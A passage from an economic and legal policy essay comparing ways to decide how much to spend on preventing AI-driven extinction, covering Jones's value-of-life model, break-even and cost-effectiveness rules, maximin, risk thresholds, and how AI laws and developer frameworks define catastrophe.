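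In his slides, Jones calls the simple VSL calculation incomplete because it leaves out how effective safety spending is. His model includes an assumption about this, and Shulman and Thornley make a different one.

In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of a year's American output, would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, about 20 times as much, and think 0.5 points more likely. Neither assumption is based on any measurement, and little of the difference comes from Shulman and Thornley counting three hazards instead of one.

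The slides end by proposing much less than 15.8 percent of output. Jones thinks it is "straightforward to justify" spending about $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of output. That is roughly $294 per American, so at $10 million per life, the spending must lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 34,000 to justify its cost. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the risk by only about 1 in 83,000, which is not enough. Scaling down Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption to this budget gives a reduction of about 1 in 7,200, which is easily enough.

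Some safety measures may be worth buying even when Jones's model gives an optimal spending level of zero. He assumes that returns diminish very slowly, so the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. If a few cheap measures could remove much of the danger, as telescopes did for asteroids, they would be worth buying even if spending a tenth of national output would not be worthwhile.

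More money could also increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000) observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having increased it, and worried about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. Jones's simulations exclude this possibility because the lowest effectiveness they allow is zero. Before a government spent such a sum, it would make sense to fund a range of smaller projects and find out which ones work, though success at making today's systems safer is only indirect evidence that a project would reduce the risk of extinction.

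Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed Jones's paper, also questioned the value it puts on a life. Gans reports in *I think we will be ok* that she inferred a value of about $750,000 per life, instead of $10 million, from what society spends on asteroid defense. With that value, Jones's condition gives 0.2 in the baseline, so spending would be zero even by his own way of counting costs. But a low asteroid defense budget is no better evidence of what a life is worth than the cost of steering columns was.

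### Delay, and who should pay

Jones's slides also list slowing AI down as a strategy, but one drawback is that more people could die in the meantime. In his scenario where AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each year without it means about 40 million more deaths worldwide. A year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost.

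Counting years of life rather than lives makes a delay easier to justify, because most of the 40 million deaths would be among old people. If they would have lived another ten years on average, and the average person has 40 years left, the delay is justified if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points. It would cause fewer deaths if the new medicines would take decades to arrive anyway. It has no benefit if nobody uses the time to make AI safer, or if a less careful developer catches up.

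Jones's model has a single decision-maker who pays for safety and gets all the benefit. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) pointed out that Jones doesn't say who this would be, and suggested national governments acting for their own citizens. Each government would then have a reason to spend too little and hope that others spend more, because most of the people it protects live in other countries.

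Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so it is too expensive for the United States alone, but it would be worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

AI companies have even less reason to spend enough on safety, since they keep the profits while everyone shares the risk. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI systems run on and using the money for safety research. The tax would make companies pay for some of the risk they create, and would also slow them down a little. To set the rate, a government would still need to know how much risk each chip adds.

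## Decision rules that do not price the loss, and what AI laws and developers use

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone run from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. The net-benefit test requires one of those estimates and a price for the lives at stake. Other decision rules need less information. Security agencies use one for terrorist attacks, whose probability nobody knows, and engineers use another for aircraft and reactors. AI laws and AI companies have so far adopted little of either.

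### Break-even analysis

A break-even analysis runs the net-benefit test backwards. The analyst puts in the cost of a measure and the size of the loss, and gets the smallest reduction in probability that would justify the cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and protects 340 million Americans from an event that would kill them all. At a VSL of $10 million, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, so the measure's benefits cover its cost if it lowers the probability of the event by about 3 in a million. Multiplying by the VSL is safe here because each American pays only $29 to lower her own risk of death by 3 in a million.

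The US Department of Homeland Security uses the method for counter-terrorism rules. It can estimate what passenger screening costs and how much damage a bomb would do, but not how many attacks would happen without the screening. OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 recommends this kind of analysis when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. If a screening rule costs $100 million a year and an attack would cause $3 billion in losses, the rule has to prevent one attack every 30 years to justify its cost. Officials can then judge whether it is likely to prevent that many.

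This approach is attractive for AI because people who disagree about the danger may still agree about a measure. The next table shows how much of the risk the $10 billion measure would have to remove. It assumes that the measure works for the whole period each estimate covers and that each estimate refers only to extinction.

| Risk of extinction | Whose estimate | Share of the risk the measure must remove |
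|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun (upper limit) | 1 in 34 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 1 in 1,300 |
| 5% | AI researchers (lower median) | 1 in 17,000 |

Break-even analysis still puts a price on the loss, so its result depends on that price. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the same $10 billion would have to lower the risk by 1 in 65,000 to break even, about five times as much. Those assumptions were a lower VSL, a heavy discount on the benefit and a catastrophe that would kill about half of Americans.

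A bigger weakness is that anyone can claim a reduction of 3 in a million, since nobody can check it. A hundred proposals could each pass this way, at a total cost of $1 trillion. Some might raise the risk by 3 in a million, for example if research meant to make AI safer also made it more capable. The method is better at rejecting measures than at approving them. A $1 trillion program would have to lower the risk by about 3 in 10,000, so anyone who agrees with LeCun that the whole risk is below 1 in 10,000 can reject it without examining the details.

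### Cost-effectiveness without a value per life

Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, wanted to avoid the price instead. Published values for preventing a global catastrophe ranged from $10 billion to infinity, and he doubted that a VSL was appropriate on that scale. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, therefore ranked measures by how much safety they buy per dollar:

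cost-effectiveness = reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe ÷ cost

He illustrated the rule with two measures. One is to track asteroids and deflect any on course to hit the Earth, at $250 million a year for 30 years. The other is to store a year's food for seven billion people, at 70 cents per person per day. The stored food would help people survive the dark, cold years after an asteroid or comet impact or a nuclear war.

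| Measure | Cost | Reduction per $1 trillion, ignoring nuclear war | Reduction per $1 trillion, including nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking and deflection | $7.5 billion | 40 in a million | 40 in a million |
| Food stockpile | $1.8 trillion | 2 in a million | 100 in a million |

The asteroid program is about 20 times as cost-effective as the food stockpile if the analysis covers only impacts, but the stockpile is more cost-effective once the analysis also covers nuclear war. An agency responsible only for asteroids would never discover this, which is why Barrett argues for analyzing all global catastrophes together. But the result depends on his rough guess that the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is between zero and 1 in 1,000, so the rule requires probabilities just as much as the net-benefit test does.

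Barrett also used it to decide how much to spend on research before acting. Suppose the best plan available today costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by 1 in a million. Research might reveal a plan that costs the same and lowers the risk by 1.2 in a million. The most the research is worth is the amount that brings the cost-effectiveness back to where it started:

cost of old plan × (new reduction ÷ old reduction) − cost of new plan

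$10 billion × 1.2 − $10 billion = $2 billion

In his example, perfect information about the risks and the measures would be worth about $2 billion if the analysis includes nuclear war and $400 million if it doesn't. Real research would be worth less because it never removes all the uncertainty.

The ranking shows what to buy first but not when to stop. Barrett suggests working down the list until the money runs out or the risk falls to a target, and he mentions a proposed target of 10^-20 a year. Either stopping rule implies a price for the loss. An official who pays $10 billion to lower the risk by one in a million, but refuses to pay $100 billion for the same reduction, values preventing the catastrophe at between $10 quadrillion and $100 quadrillion. With eight billion people alive, that is $1.25 million to $12.5 million per person.

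The rule also counts every event as either a global catastrophe or nothing. A pandemic that killed 50 million people might fall below the threshold, in which case preventing it would add nothing to a measure's score.

### Maximin and Sunstein's principle

Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. A country using maximin to decide whether to license or ban a powerful AI system would compare the worst outcome of licensing it with the worst outcome of banning it.

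| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| License it | Great wealth | Extinction |
| Ban it | Life as it is now | Life as it is now |

Maximin favors the ban whether the chance of danger is 50 percent or one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected to this in 1975 with the example of someone in New York who has to choose between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should take the dull job.

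The table also leaves out the worst possible outcome of a ban, which is that an engineered virus might kill everyone when the AI system could have helped stop it. If the official adds that possibility, extinction is the worst outcome of both options and maximin can't choose between them. A stricter rule against any action that might lead to extinction would forbid both the license and the ban. The result under either rule therefore depends on which remote possibilities the official thinks to include.

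The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to use maximin only when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a realistic threat of disaster from the other options. He took most of these conditions from John Rawls. AI arguably meets all of them except the one about gains. In one of Jones's scenarios, AI doubles life expectancy, and many people would care a great deal about that.

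Cass Sunstein is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the science is certain. But he makes an exception when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. In that case, he thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", and he wants regulators to achieve it as cheaply as they can. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that critics of AI regulation who rely on his book *Laws of Fear* tend to overlook this exception.

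This is much more sensible than maximin, since an official can weigh the cost of the margin. But it is vague about how large the margin should be, and whether it applies depends on what counts as an assigned probability. Experts have made many estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, but they disagree by a factor of almost 10,000. If those estimates count, the ordinary calculation applies; otherwise, the principle does. A single new study that most people found convincing could therefore move AI from one rule to the other and sharply change the policy, even if its estimate was close to what people had already guessed.

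### Fixed probability limits

Engineers often work to a fixed limit on the probability of a specified harm, and an activity can go ahead only if the estimated probability is below that limit. The criterion lines for industrial accidents are limits of this kind, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives others. American aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year, that allows one such failure every ten years. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

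Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. For a risk of extinction, the same limit would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied these limits from other industries or countries rather than deriving them. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Shipping regulators are an exception. They took aviation's good safety record as a model, calculated aviation's benefit to society per death, using company revenues to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This would be hard to do for AI because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

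A limit for AI would also need a unit over which to measure risk. Aviation uses hours of flight, and the nuclear industry uses years of operation. If each new model could carry a one in a million chance of extinction and companies released 100 models a year, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. A limit on the harm within 12 months of release would fit companies' planning cycles, but it would leave out harm from a terrorist group that takes three years to build a weapon.

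A limit on risk is hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a limit, use it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then mostly test for those capabilities.

For example, suppose ten groups a year try to release a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A regulator decides that AI may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack. The model can then raise each group's chance by up to 1 in 10,000, which would double it. The company sets its capability threshold at a laboratory skill that would help a group about that much. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by 1 in 1,000 and stay within the limit.

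The company can test for the laboratory skill, but the number of groups and their chances of success are still guesses. With 100 groups instead of ten, the threshold would have to be ten times stricter. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and say that, for now, a limit on risk should inform decisions but not determine them.

They also worry that companies would produce low estimates in order to pass. One remedy they suggest is to split the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each might assess one step, such as the idea, getting the pathogen, growing it, preparing it or releasing it. Assessors who see only one step would find it harder to aim for a convenient total. But if optimism leads all five to halve their probabilities, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

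### How AI laws define a catastrophe

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by estimated risk, by capability or in other ways. The laws and codes that followed have mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training compute is easy to check but is a very rough sign of danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can meet their duties under the act. Companies that sign it agree to sort each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, and to explain why they consider a given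 tier acceptable. They must allow a safety margin and should not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria. They may include probability estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Before later amendments, its threshold was 100 people or $1 billion.

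OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher threshold for severe harm: death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage (reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

| Text | People killed or badly injured | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
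| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Around $100 million |

The last column shows the damage divided by the number of people. The figures for the two American states are close to the official VSL, but this may well be a coincidence. All of these figures define which harms a rule covers, not the price of a life, and a serious injury counts as much as a death.

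Legal definitions of catastrophe also don't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention. Under California's SB 53, an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills eight billion are both catastrophes, and the law doesn't give a probability at which either becomes unacceptable. This is reasonable for a law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, since a low threshold means more incidents get reported. A government deciding whether to allow a model would need more than this definition.

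### What the developers use

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, but that no company seemed to have a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm it would accept. This had changed little by 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers still mostly used capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

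OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a new one. The framework's figures for deaths and damage help classify capabilities, but OpenAI attaches no probability to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework 10 percent on whether it states, at least partly in numbers, how much risk the company will tolerate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels.

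Anthropic comes closest to the language of cost-benefit analysis. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company says it aims to ensure that, for the world at large, the benefits of its models exceed their costs. It promises regular Risk Reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But the need for stronger safeguards depends on a model's capabilities or how people use it. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another is the ability to replace all of the company's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

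At the weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't put a number on "strong" or "significantly". Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. That would be a real advance on capability tests alone, but an estimate only constrains a company that has decided beforehand what level of risk is unacceptable.

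Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to setting a limit. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave up this approach in 2026 because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

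Whether that is right depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Suppose it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and two rivals would add 5 in 1,000 each without its influence. If they copy its safety methods and reduce their risk to 4 in 1,000 each, the total is 9 in 1,000 with the careful company and 10 in 1,000 without it, so it should stay. If they only get down to 4.75 in 1,000 each, the total with it is 10.5 in 1,000, so it should leave. Nobody has measured this influence, and every developer has a reason to think its own is large.

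Many developers now use "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to some baseline, which has a similar problem. It makes sense for hazards like cyberattacks, which existed before AI. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers choose different baselines. Koessler and colleagues had already warned that if the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10 percent, every step looks small, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original.

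### The legal case for precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, and that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify waiting. They conclude that governments aren't free to choose among these decision rules.

Druzin and colleagues start from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures". Treaties on climate change, biodiversity and chemicals contain similar language. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that extends to public health and dangerous technologies. They combine it with the right to life, which human rights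 treaties require states to protect, and conclude that states must regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

Courts have partly accepted a legal duty to take precautions. In a 2011 case about seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Five years earlier, a World Trade Organization panel had observed that no international court had yet ruled authoritatively that precaution is a general principle of law. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment, and others think it permits states to regulate without requiring them to.

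Druzin and colleagues would go further and make AI developers show that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to do so in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. For extinction risk, requiring proof of safety might amount to a ban, since even the physicists at Brookhaven had trouble producing a safety case that nobody could fault.

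Druzin and colleagues argue that the word "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration does not require a net-benefit test, because choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal is different from asking whether the goal is worth its cost. The European Commission took a similar position in 2000, writing that judging whether a precaution is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

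This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish what the goal should be. A state could meet a duty to act by spending $1 million on safety tests or by banning large models altogether, and neither the precautionary principle nor the right to life determines which it should choose. UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life by improving health, so a ban that delayed new medicines might threaten the right it was meant to protect.

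Opponents of regulation use costs and benefits to argue for waiting. John McGinnis, a law professor cited by Druzin and colleagues, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus on the danger. But uncertainty is not evidence that a risk is small. In the break-even example, even at LeCun's upper limit, a $10 billion measure would be worth its cost if it removed at least a thirty-fourth of the risk.

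### Leigh's case for keeping the calculation

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, defended a different use of cost-benefit analysis in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and it makes expected values hard to use. But Leigh argues that without cost-benefit analysis, economists would lose a disciplined way of thinking about how much extinction would destroy.

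He adds a survival term to the usual formula for social welfare. The term equals 1 in every year that humanity exists and 0 in every year after extinction. A recession lowers the value of a few years before the economy recovers, while extinction reduces the value of every later year to zero. The formula can therefore count both a policy's benefits from making people richer and its benefits from making humanity more likely to survive.

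Leigh also thinks uncertainty strengthens the case for acting, because no one would survive extinction to learn from the mistake. This supports paying something to keep options open, but it doesn't establish how much, and it is also uncertain whether a given safety measure works.

He relies on Jones for how much to spend, including an estimate that spending above 8 percent of output would be justified even for people who care only about themselves. That estimate counts the cost of a decade's spending only once, and most of the justified spending disappears when the cost is counted every year. The mistake is still some evidence for Leigh's side of the argument. Because Jones wrote down his assumptions, other people can find the error and work out how much difference it makes, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "a large margin of safety" or "a strong argument".

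Leigh took his numbers from academic papers and presented them in a lecture, not an official appraisal. No government appears to have published a full cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risk from AI.
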